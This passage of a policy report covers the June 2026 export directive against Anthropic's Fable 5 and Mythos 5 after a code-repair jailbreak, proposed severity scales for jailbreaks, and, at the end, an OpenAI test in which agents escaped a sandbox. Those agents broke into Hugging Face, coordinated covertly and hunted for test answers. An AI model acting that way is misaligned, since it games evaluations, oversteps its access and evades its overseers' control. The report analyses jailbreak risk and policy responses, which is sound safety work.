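Other disputes had already damaged Anthropic's relations with the government. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that would get access to Mythos. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government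 asked. News reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link with China.

This background helps explain why the directive also covered Mythos 5. A way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards has little bearing on Mythos 5, whose approved users already face fewer safeguards. But officials worried about which foreign organisations could use Mythos had a reason to control both models. Commerce would probably not have acted that Friday without Amazon's call, but the NSA's earlier campaign suggests that some restriction might have come anyway.

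### The directive of 12 June

The two sides give different accounts of 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without providing further details. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. Ninety minutes is very little time to train and test a classifier, so fixing the jailbreak may not have been a realistic option. Anthropic argued that the technique was simple and worked on other models, and it left Fable 5 running.

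At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was needed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, the programmer Simon Willison published the log of a script that had been sending Fable 5 a message every minute and received its last answer shortly before 10 p.m.

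Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Lutnick that evening after realising the company would have to take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. Export law concerns foreign recipients, and American users lost the model only because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality. If the official's account is right, Lutnick used Anthropic's inability to check nationality to get a domestic recall that export law gave him no obvious power to order.

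The shutdown also affected companies that had built the models into their products. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to search for internal tools and automated agents that might still send requests to either model, and to identify which staff were foreign nationals.

### The legal basis

Commentators had to guess at the law until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and this is why accounts of it disagree. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, for example, pointed to a power over exports connected with weapons of mass destruction. Lutnick had in fact cited two other provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

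- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which Commerce can set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, under which Commerce can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

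The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. It had often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never used one to control an AI model.

The directive fit the regulations poorly. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the directive covered every foreign person in the world, such as a Canadian accountant or a French hospital. Lutnick did not say what military intelligence use he feared.

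Using a chatbot is also probably not an export, because the user sends a prompt and receives an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if nobody transferred the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would give Commerce power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

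Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can use a model's answers to copy its abilities through distillation, so giving them access slowly transfers the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing the model to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States as an export. Distilling a model is harder, so it would be odd to treat access to one more strictly.

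Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, proposed a theory more favourable to the government. The regulations control information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item, and the model's answers might count if they helped build tools for cyberattacks. On this theory, a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if Fable 5's safeguards could not stop such answers, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

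On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the directive. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that the law protects the free exchange of informational materials. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

### Section 3(c), ten days on

Trump's order of 2 June said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a mandatory licensing requirement. Ryan Baasch, a senior White House economic official, had pushed for that language, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told an AI company that it needed a licence.

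The directive did not breach section 3(c), because the clause limits only the powers in section 3 and Lutnick relied on a statute Congress passed in 2018. As policy, though, the directive is hard to reconcile with the order. Companies had been promised a voluntary review before release, but Anthropic faced a compulsory licence after release, under criteria it had never seen. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the order. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a commentary in Transformer, criticized officials for bypassing their own framework and choosing the least accountable tool they had.

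An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. This would amount to a licensing system, even if the government never writes it into a regulation. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, without a directive.

### The government's case

Officials made most of their case through David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and through unnamed sources. Sacks described Amazon as a "highly credible trusted partner" of Anthropic and the government. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. In his view, Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

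There is a reasonable argument for the suspension. Anthropic had said for two months that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, so a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards could matter more than the same flaw in a weaker model. An official gave Axios this reason for not acting against other companies. Amazon's researchers had found the technique within two days of the launch, and a foreign intelligence service might find it as quickly. A government that can't yet tell whether a flaw is serious may prefer to suspend the model, because it can reverse a suspension but not a cyberattack. Another source complained of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said that the government would not have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

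But the argument justifies only a short pause while experts test the finding, and officials seem to have had no clear idea of what would end the suspension. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, which no company knows how to build. Willison quotes an Axios report in which a source suggested the solution might be for Anthropic to change its attitude until "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

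Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the directive's other prominent supporter, presented it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic earlier in the year. This made it easier for critics to see the jailbreak as a pretext. There is no direct evidence that it was one, and Bessent, who received Jassy's warning, had earlier worked to improve relations with the company.

### Anthropic's case

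Anthropic complied, but objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued in its statement that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially stop all new releases. This is hard to dispute, since CNAS also considers every model vulnerable to some jailbreak. Anthropic also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

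The company wanted Congress to create a fair and transparent process, grounded in technical facts, for blocking unsafe models. Earlier that month, Amodei had published an essay proposing that the government be able to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. The Commerce directive gave the government that power over Fable 5 without the outside assessment or the safeguards he had proposed.

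Anthropic's handling of the report is easier to criticise. A partner with a strong security team had reported a bypass of the safeguards that the product's safety depended on, and Anthropic's first public response was that the finding was minor. Anthropic may well have been right, but the government had to rely largely on the word of the company selling the model, and the detailed comparison with weaker models came out only on 30 June. An earlier comparison, checked by CAISI, would have given Bessent and Lutnick better evidence to weigh against Amazon's account.

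### "Fix this code"

Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. Defenders routinely find bugs, fix them and test the fixes, and she considered help with this work the most valuable thing an AI model can do for security. She argued that a developer could not remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software. She also expected foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 within months.

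Moussouris thought the directive repeated the mistake of the Wassenaar controls. She sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, and according to an interview with The Atlantic that Willison quotes, she wasn't a paid advocate for Anthropic.

The technique was still a jailbreak by the usual definition, because Fable 5 did something its safeguards should have blocked. Moussouris is really objecting to where Anthropic set the boundary. A model has to find a flaw in code to repair it, and anyone who compares the old version with the new one can learn where the flaw was. A classifier therefore can't reliably separate repairing flaws from finding them.

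An attacker can exploit the same overlap by asking for repairs to somebody else's software. Moussouris's answer works best for easy flaws, which other models would find anyway. If only a Mythos-class model could find the flaw, an attacker might learn a valuable secret from the repair. That is a good reason to restrict how hard such a model searches unfamiliar code, but not to stop it from repairing known bugs.

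Many security professionals agreed with her about the directive. On 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. According to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* (2026), 126 people soon signed it, including the founder of Google's main project for testing open-source software and a former AI official at the NSA. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

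Their numbers show how much defenders rely on these tools, but add little to the evidence about the jailbreak. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report. Some in the profession also criticized the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the directive, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, thought the letter contradicted itself and pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos.

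### Questions from Congress

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu wanted to know, among other things:

- what evidence Commerce had of a risk of military intelligence use, and who had evaluated it;
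- whether other public models had the same ability, and whether Commerce had tested them to the same standard;
- when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether they gave it the facts and a chance to fix the problem;
- whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies;
- what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide.

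They asked for answers by 26 June and offered a classified discussion. A company facing a recall would normally expect to have most of these answers before it had to comply.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer oversight of AI, accepted that the government might sometimes need to restrict exports of frontier models. But he told CyberScoop (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*) that any restrictions should follow clear rules and consistent standards. He questioned whether national security or hostility towards Anthropic was driving the decision, and called for a law on testing and approving frontier models.

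### The terms of return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington within two days, but the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. They became more productive as the discussion grew more technical. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown went through the model's behaviour in detail with government specialists, according to Axios.

Lutnick addressed his first concession to Brown, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. From 26 June, Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 to organisations on a government-approved list and to their foreign employees, and its own foreign staff could use the model again. Lutnick could change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under the original restriction. Mythos 5 returned first, despite having fewer safeguards, because officials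 could control who had it.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

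Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more detail:

- A new classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.
- The government gets earlier access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help with testing.
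- Anthropic promptly tells officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and lets them test the safeguards it builds in response.
- The company provides computing power and staff for joint research, and takes part in the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities under the June order.
- Outside researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for disclosing security flaws, and a new team monitors the main reporting channels around the clock.

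Anthropic also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Some of these measures would have been useful even without a suspension. Officials who have tested a model's safeguards before its release are less likely to panic over the first jailbreak afterwards, and a standing channel for reports should make it less likely that the next report arrives through a chief executive's phone call. But the arrangement is voluntary only in form, because Lutnick can bring back the licence requirement if he decides that Anthropic has fallen short. It also applies to only one company. Isaac Harris, who heads a non-profit on AI and national security, saw it as the start of a process for American models, but pointed out that nobody knew how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models.

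In the prospectus for its public offering in October, Anthropic warned investors that the government could take action similar to the June suspension, and that this could seriously harm the company's reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### The cost to defenders and the risk removed

The suspension removed almost no risk for the tasks in the Amazon report, because an attacker could have gotten the same help from GPT-5.5 or by downloading Kimi K2.7. The suspension would have removed more risk if the technique also worked on difficult flaws, and the government may have confidential results showing that it did. Taking Mythos 5 offline might also have prevented an unreliable partner from misusing it, although Anthropic says it had already cut off a company that worried officials.

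Defenders lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, and the approved American organisations lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. They could still use Anthropic's other models, which limited the damage, but maintainers were already struggling with the large number of flaws from Project Glasswing. Partners abroad waited longer for Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on which other organisations could regain access. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reported that the shutdown had angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

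On the public evidence, the suspension was not worth the disruption. CNAS describes responses that a government could match to the severity of a jailbreak, ranging from patching it, to restricting access to people with verified identities, to cutting off the public. Commerce went straight to cutting off the public. Anthropic could have sent all code repair requests to Opus 4.8 for a few days while CAISI checked the finding. This would have annoyed programmers, but it would have covered the suspected gap and left everyone else with a working model.

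The new classifier disrupts users less than the suspension did, but the disruption may last longer. Anthropic has not said how many more harmless coding requests the classifier flags, so outsiders can't weigh the disruption against the benefit. The 99% figure applies to the technique in the report, not to variations on it. An attacker could also keep trying, though switching models would be easier for flaws this simple.

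Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would make the model less useful for defence. In July she wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this had happened, because debugging is a large part of defensive work and Fable 5 now passed more of it to a weaker model. She was right about that effect but partly wrong about whether Anthropic could fix the behaviour, since the company did block the reported technique. She also warned that other American companies would make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid being placed under export controls themselves. Large organisations may be able to get Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, but small companies and volunteers who maintain open-source software probably can't, and are limited to what Fable 5's classifiers allow.

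## Scales for judging how serious a jailbreak is, July 2026

When the Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Fable 5, it had no agreed way to measure how serious the jailbreak found by Amazon's researchers was. Anthropic stressed that the jailbreak was narrow, and the administration stressed that a credible partner had reported it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could not tell from either point how much the technique would help an attacker.

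CNAS and Anthropic each proposed a way to fill this gap. CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, while the model was still offline. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, which it was writing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic wanted the scale to give developers and governments consistent terms for discussing the risk of each jailbreak.

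A common scale would also let officials compare companies by the severity of their jailbreaks, not just the number. But a scale is of little use without instructions for applying it. In 2016 the Obama administration adopted a severity scale from 0 to 5 for cyber incidents. CISSM's *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a University of Maryland policy brief, criticised the directive behind the scale for giving no standard way to rate incidents.

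### How software flaws get a score

Security teams have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) since 2005. An analyst answers fixed questions about how hard a flaw is to exploit, such as whether the attacker needs a login or has to trick someone into clicking a link, and about how much it would damage a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A published formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or higher is critical. Log4Shell, the flaw in Log4j that got Alibaba Cloud into trouble with a Chinese ministry in 2021, scored 10 because anyone on the internet could use it to take over a server without logging in.

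CVSS suits jailbreaks badly, since a jailbroken chatbot may do none of these three kinds of damage.

CVSS also has a known weakness in its own field. Its basic score describes the flaw and doesn't change with how many criminals are using it, and attackers never exploit most high-scoring flaws. In 2019 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told federal agencies to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems within 15 days. In 2021 it added a separate list of flaws that attackers were known to be using, with its own deadlines. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's draft as explicitly modelled on CVSS, so the draft's designers could learn from this history.

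### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's draft has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
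| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | The attacker does most of the work | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so obvious that it might as well be |

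Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in handling language models. A jailbreak might give an expert hacker valuable help but require a specialist in prompting to use it. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If only a few of the model's answers work and it takes an expert to pick them out, the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

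The reviewer scores capability gain from 0 to 4 and adds that score to the other three. The total sets a provisional level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the highest totals fall in CJS-4. For example, Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to an attack on a database of the kind found in common tutorials.

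Adding the scores makes sense if each point stands for a multiple, as on an earthquake scale. A technique that helps twice as much and reaches three times as many attackers is then six times as bad, and adding points is equivalent to that multiplication. Anthropic calls its scale logarithmic only "in spirit", so the arithmetic isn't this exact. But the comparison helps explain the most important rule in the draft, which is that if capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Multiplying by zero would give a useless technique a total of zero, however public or easy it is. Adding points can't do that, so Anthropic has a separate rule for it.

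The provisional level is also a floor. A reviewer can raise it but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The model produced something dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix the jailbreak soon.
- The jailbreak combines with other unrepaired ones to create a materially greater risk.

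This stops a company from adding up the scores and then deciding that the finding is less worrying than it looks. The company can still score leniently, and if it marks capability gain as 0 instead of 1, the other three axes no longer count. Anthropic also leaves unclear whether a reviewer can raise a finding's severity after a zero has ended the scoring.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

In the draft's appendix, Anthropic describes a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell. It assumes that no other tool or model could have done this in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been severe then. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is 0 and the level drops to CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

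CVSS still rates Log4Shell 10 out of 10, because an unpatched server is in as much danger as ever. A jailbreak that helps an attacker find the flaw can reasonably be rated less serious, because the attacker no longer needs a jailbroken model to find it.

The 2021 version also shows why reviewers need some discretion. Suppose a trusted researcher kept the technique secret and it found only Log4Shell. It would score 0 for breadth and discoverability, so its total might look modest even though the flaw was in a vast number of programs. A reviewer could raise the level because of the output alone.

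An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell in 2021 without a jailbroken model, which complicates Anthropic's example. If skilled people count among the resources an attacker already has, the jailbreak would have saved expert labour without making anything newly possible. That could still be a large gain, since few criminals employ people that skilled.

Scores that depend on the available tools go out of date. Epoch AI put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, so a jailbreak rated critical when the model was released might deserve a much lower rating a year later. Anyone keeping a database of these scores would have to date each one and check it again.

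### Scoring the Fable 5 finding

The public accounts of the Amazon report are detailed enough to score it on the scale. The scores below are unofficial estimates, and someone who had read the report might choose others. Nobody has shown that the technique also works on difficult, unpublished flaws that other models can't find, but the right-hand column assumes that it does.

| Axis | On the published evidence | If it also found difficult, unpublished flaws |
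|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because much weaker models did the same tasks | 3 or 4, because even experts would benefit |
| Breadth | Not scored | Low to middling: it worked on several flaws, but only through requests to repair code |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Middling: the researchers took several manual steps to turn repairs into test scripts |
| Discoverability | Not scored | High: the request was simple, and Amazon's researchers found it within two days |
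| Result | CJS-0 | One of the more serious levels |

The score of zero is the judgement most open to challenge. It relies on Anthropic's own comparison with weaker models, and the government has not published its test results. A stricter reviewer might give a 1 if Fable 5 did the work noticeably faster or more reliably than those models, and the other axes would then count.

Discoverability is hard to score for a different reason. Amazon reported the technique privately, which suggests a low score under Anthropic's rubric, but asking a model to fix code is about as obvious as a technique can be, which suggests a full score. The higher score seems right, because another team could have thought of the technique the same week, however discreet Amazon was.

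Alongside the scale, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5 should block. The tasks in the Amazon report fall into three of the list's categories. Fixing simple or already identified flaws is benign. Finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk, although the classifiers still block much of it. Developing exploits is high-risk. The single piece of exploit code therefore came from a category that Anthropic intends to block, but the finding as a whole can still be CJS-0 because the scale measures what one attacker gained on one occasion, while the list measures how dangerous a type of task is in general.

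The same report could be rated CJS-0 or close to critical, depending on an experiment with no published result. The scale would have been most useful on 12 June as a reason to run that experiment. Officials could have given the same code to several other models in an afternoon, then decided whether to test harder flaws over the weekend.

### CNAS's axes and its standing process

CNAS also proposed four axes, and three of them resemble Anthropic's.

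| CNAS axis | Range | Nearest axis in the CJS draft |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | One prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields | Breadth, though only within hacking |
| Depth | A single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task by an agent | None, though ease of weaponization covers part of it |
| Unlocks | From minor or already available abilities to severe harm otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
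| Diffusion | From one sophisticated team to a prompt that anyone can copy | Discoverability |

Depth is a useful addition. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 at first worked only in single exchanges, but within days it also worked in longer agentic tasks. That change moves the jailbreak from one end of the CNAS depth axis towards the other. Under Anthropic's draft, it would change the score only to the extent that it gave the attacker more help or less work.

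CNAS did not assign points or explain how to combine the axes, so two analysts could agree on every fact and still disagree about the overall severity. That was the trouble with the 2016 incident scale. CNAS put more effort into what happens around the assessment:

1. CAISI and the National Security Agency receive the report.
2. They reproduce the attack and try variations on it.
3. They test it on models from other companies.
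4. They assess its severity on the four axes.
5. They share the result across government and authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the risk.
6. The government chooses a response in proportion to the severity.

The two agencies would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Meeting monthly matters because the balance can shift within a month, as it did in early 2026 when UK AISI's new attack method followed Anthropic's improved classifiers.

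Steps 2 and 3 would have made the most difference in June. A jailbreak that works on only one company's model might justify restricting that model. If it works on every company's model, or if a downloadable model can do the same thing without a jailbreak, restricting one product mostly inconveniences its users. The government can then do more by protecting the likely targets, which CNAS lists as a possible response. If a jailbreak exposed a way to attack hospital networks, for instance, officials could help hospitals patch their networks.

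Anthropic's draft includes severity scores but no recommended responses. An official who learns that a finding is rated CJS-3 still doesn't know whether to phone the company or suspend the model. Software specialists had the same problem with CVSS, and some now use decision trees that lead to a specific action, such as patching immediately or waiting for the next update. The Anthropic and CNAS proposals would work better together, with Anthropic's scoring as step 4 of the CNAS process.

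### Who does the scoring

A developer that scores a jailbreak of its own product has an interest in a low score, because a high one could delay a launch or, after June, bring an export control. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies already dispute how serious findings are. A scoring formula gives them more specific points to dispute.

A technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores 0 on the discoverability axis, so a company can lower a jailbreak's score without fixing anything by having the finder sign a non-disclosure agreement. Keeping a technique secret does make it harder for criminals to obtain, but the lower score is justified only if nobody else finds the technique, which the company has no way to know.

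Government officials aren't neutral either. An agency may prefer a high score if it wants more control over a company's models, or a low one if it has just approved a model. Still, CAISI is better placed than most to check capability gain, because its testers can often compare what a model does when jailbroken with what it does without safeguards.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British non-profit run by industry experts, rates cyberattacks from 1 to 5 and publishes the results for free (Jackson, 2025, *Cyber Attack Severity Rating System Established in UK*). Its rating system would need changes for jailbreaks. An outage at a retailer is visible to everyone, but people assessing a jailbreak would need access to a secret technique that may not have harmed anyone yet.

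The AI industry has moved towards setting the standard itself. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned a safety standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* (Ferreira, 2026).

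The Forum's proposal suggests that the ideas in Anthropic's draft have support beyond one company. By early December, there was no public sign that CAISI had adopted either scale or that a court or regulator had relied on one. In October, however, the White House imposed an AI reporting mandate after Anthropic reported incidents involving government systems, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). More reports would make a common scale more useful, because officials would have to decide which to handle first.

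### What counts as an available tool

Capability gain depends on what the attacker could already do, and reasonable people can choose different baselines. Anthropic's examples of existing tools include vulnerability scanners, public exploit kits and "comparable publicly deployed resources". The Frontier Model Forum called the choice of baseline an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

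The hardest case is another company's jailbroken model. In July FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. A criminal with $300 can therefore already use whatever capabilities a jailbroken Grok has.

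If reviewers accept a lower score for a jailbreak because another model offers the same capability, each company can use the others' failures to excuse its own. Suppose two companies release equally capable models and researchers jailbreak both. The first company scores its jailbreak as CJS-0 because attackers can use the second model, and the second company scores its own as CJS-0 because attackers can use the first. Both can truthfully report no capability gain, even though attackers can now do something that nobody could do the year before.

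Reviewers could avoid this by leaving out any tool that is available only because of an unrepaired jailbreak. Open-weight models would still count, since nobody can recall them. Under that rule, the Fable 5 finding would probably stay at 0 because Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, did the same tasks, but the score would no longer depend on how well a competitor had protected its products.

CJS rates one finding at a time, so it can't show how secure a model is overall. A model with a single reported CJS-2 jailbreak might be very secure or might have attracted little attention. FAR.AI's ranking is better evidence about a model's safeguards as a whole because it compares the cost of breaking competing models under the same conditions.

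### Small findings that add up

A hacker who breaks into a company usually has to complete several stages, such as finding a weakness, getting in, gaining more privileges and removing data. If four narrow jailbreaks each unblock one of these stages, each gets a low score for breadth, and its capability gain may be small because the attacker still has to do the other three stages. But an attacker with all four jailbreaks could hand most of the attack to the model.

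Anthropic's draft lets a reviewer raise the level when findings combine like this, but the reviewer has to know about all of them. A criminal can use one company's model for the first stage of an attack and a competitor's for the second, in which case neither company would see the whole attack. A government team that collected reports from every company might see all of it, which is another argument for the CNAS process.

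Many minor jailbreaks aren't always as serious as one major one. If each level were five times as serious as the one below, 25 findings at CJS-1 would equal one at CJS-3, but 25 ways to get the same mediocre phishing email help a criminal little more than one would. They matter mainly to the developer, because they show that fixing jailbreaks one at a time isn't working. Officials who receive scores should therefore also ask how many findings there were and whether they gave access to different abilities.

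A score of zero carries a similar risk, because "informational" findings are easily forgotten, and a technique that extracted only trivial material from one model may extract something dangerous from the next. The tester could record the technique separately from its score and rerun it on each new release.

### Biology and agents

The four axes could apply to biological weapons, but measuring capability gain would be much harder. For a software flaw, testers can run other tools on the same code and see whether the attack works. Nobody can ethically test a biological weapon, so researchers have to compare how well people plan or perform harmless substitute tasks with and without the model. That takes weeks or months, which is too long for a decision about a newly reported jailbreak.

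A biological scale would also need a weight for help to novices. Anthropic's draft gives more weight to help that is useful to experts, which is reasonable for hacking, where novices can already download attack tools. In biology, a lack of expertise is one of the main things that stops people with bad intentions, so a jailbreak could still be serious if it helped beginners correct their mistakes, even if experts would learn nothing from it.

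0DIN, a bug bounty programme started by Mozilla, already scores jailbreaks in areas other than hacking. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a 0 to 10 score for ranking jailbreak techniques and an automated test of whether an answer about anthrax contains the kinds of detail a weapon would need. The test is quick and repeatable, but an answer can include the right kinds of detail and still be wrong, so the test is closer to measuring whether the model complied than how much its answer would increase someone's capabilities.

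A broader proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI, with safeguards for each level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They are based on laboratory biosafety levels, which rate what a laboratory handles rather than each leak. Officials would not have to rush to measure capability gain after every jailbreak, but they would still need a way to judge whether a particular bypass had made a model's safeguards inadequate for its level.

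The scales have a different limit when applied to agents. In a prompt injection, the attacker may learn nothing and need no help with hacking, because the damage comes from the victim's own assistant and the accounts it can use. Capability gain could be close to zero even if an office loses its email archive. CVSS handles this case better because it scores the exposure of confidential data. When an agent leaves its test environment without any attacker, there is no jailbreak to score. Officials would need to know what the agent could reach, what it did there and how quickly someone stopped it, and neither proposal has an axis for any of these.

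## The OpenAI test incident and the AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July 2026 that, earlier that month, two of its models had left a test environment during an internal hacking test, got onto the open internet, and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had jailbroken the models or told them to do this. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Two days after the announcement, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a model. They cited the break-in as a reason for the bill, but the bill would probably not have prevented it.

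### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off its classifiers to see what the models could do without them. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal download service. They got out by exploiting a flaw in that service that its maker didn't know about.

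The agents were looking for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left each other messages inside the download service, shared passwords and divided up the work. Some inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions.

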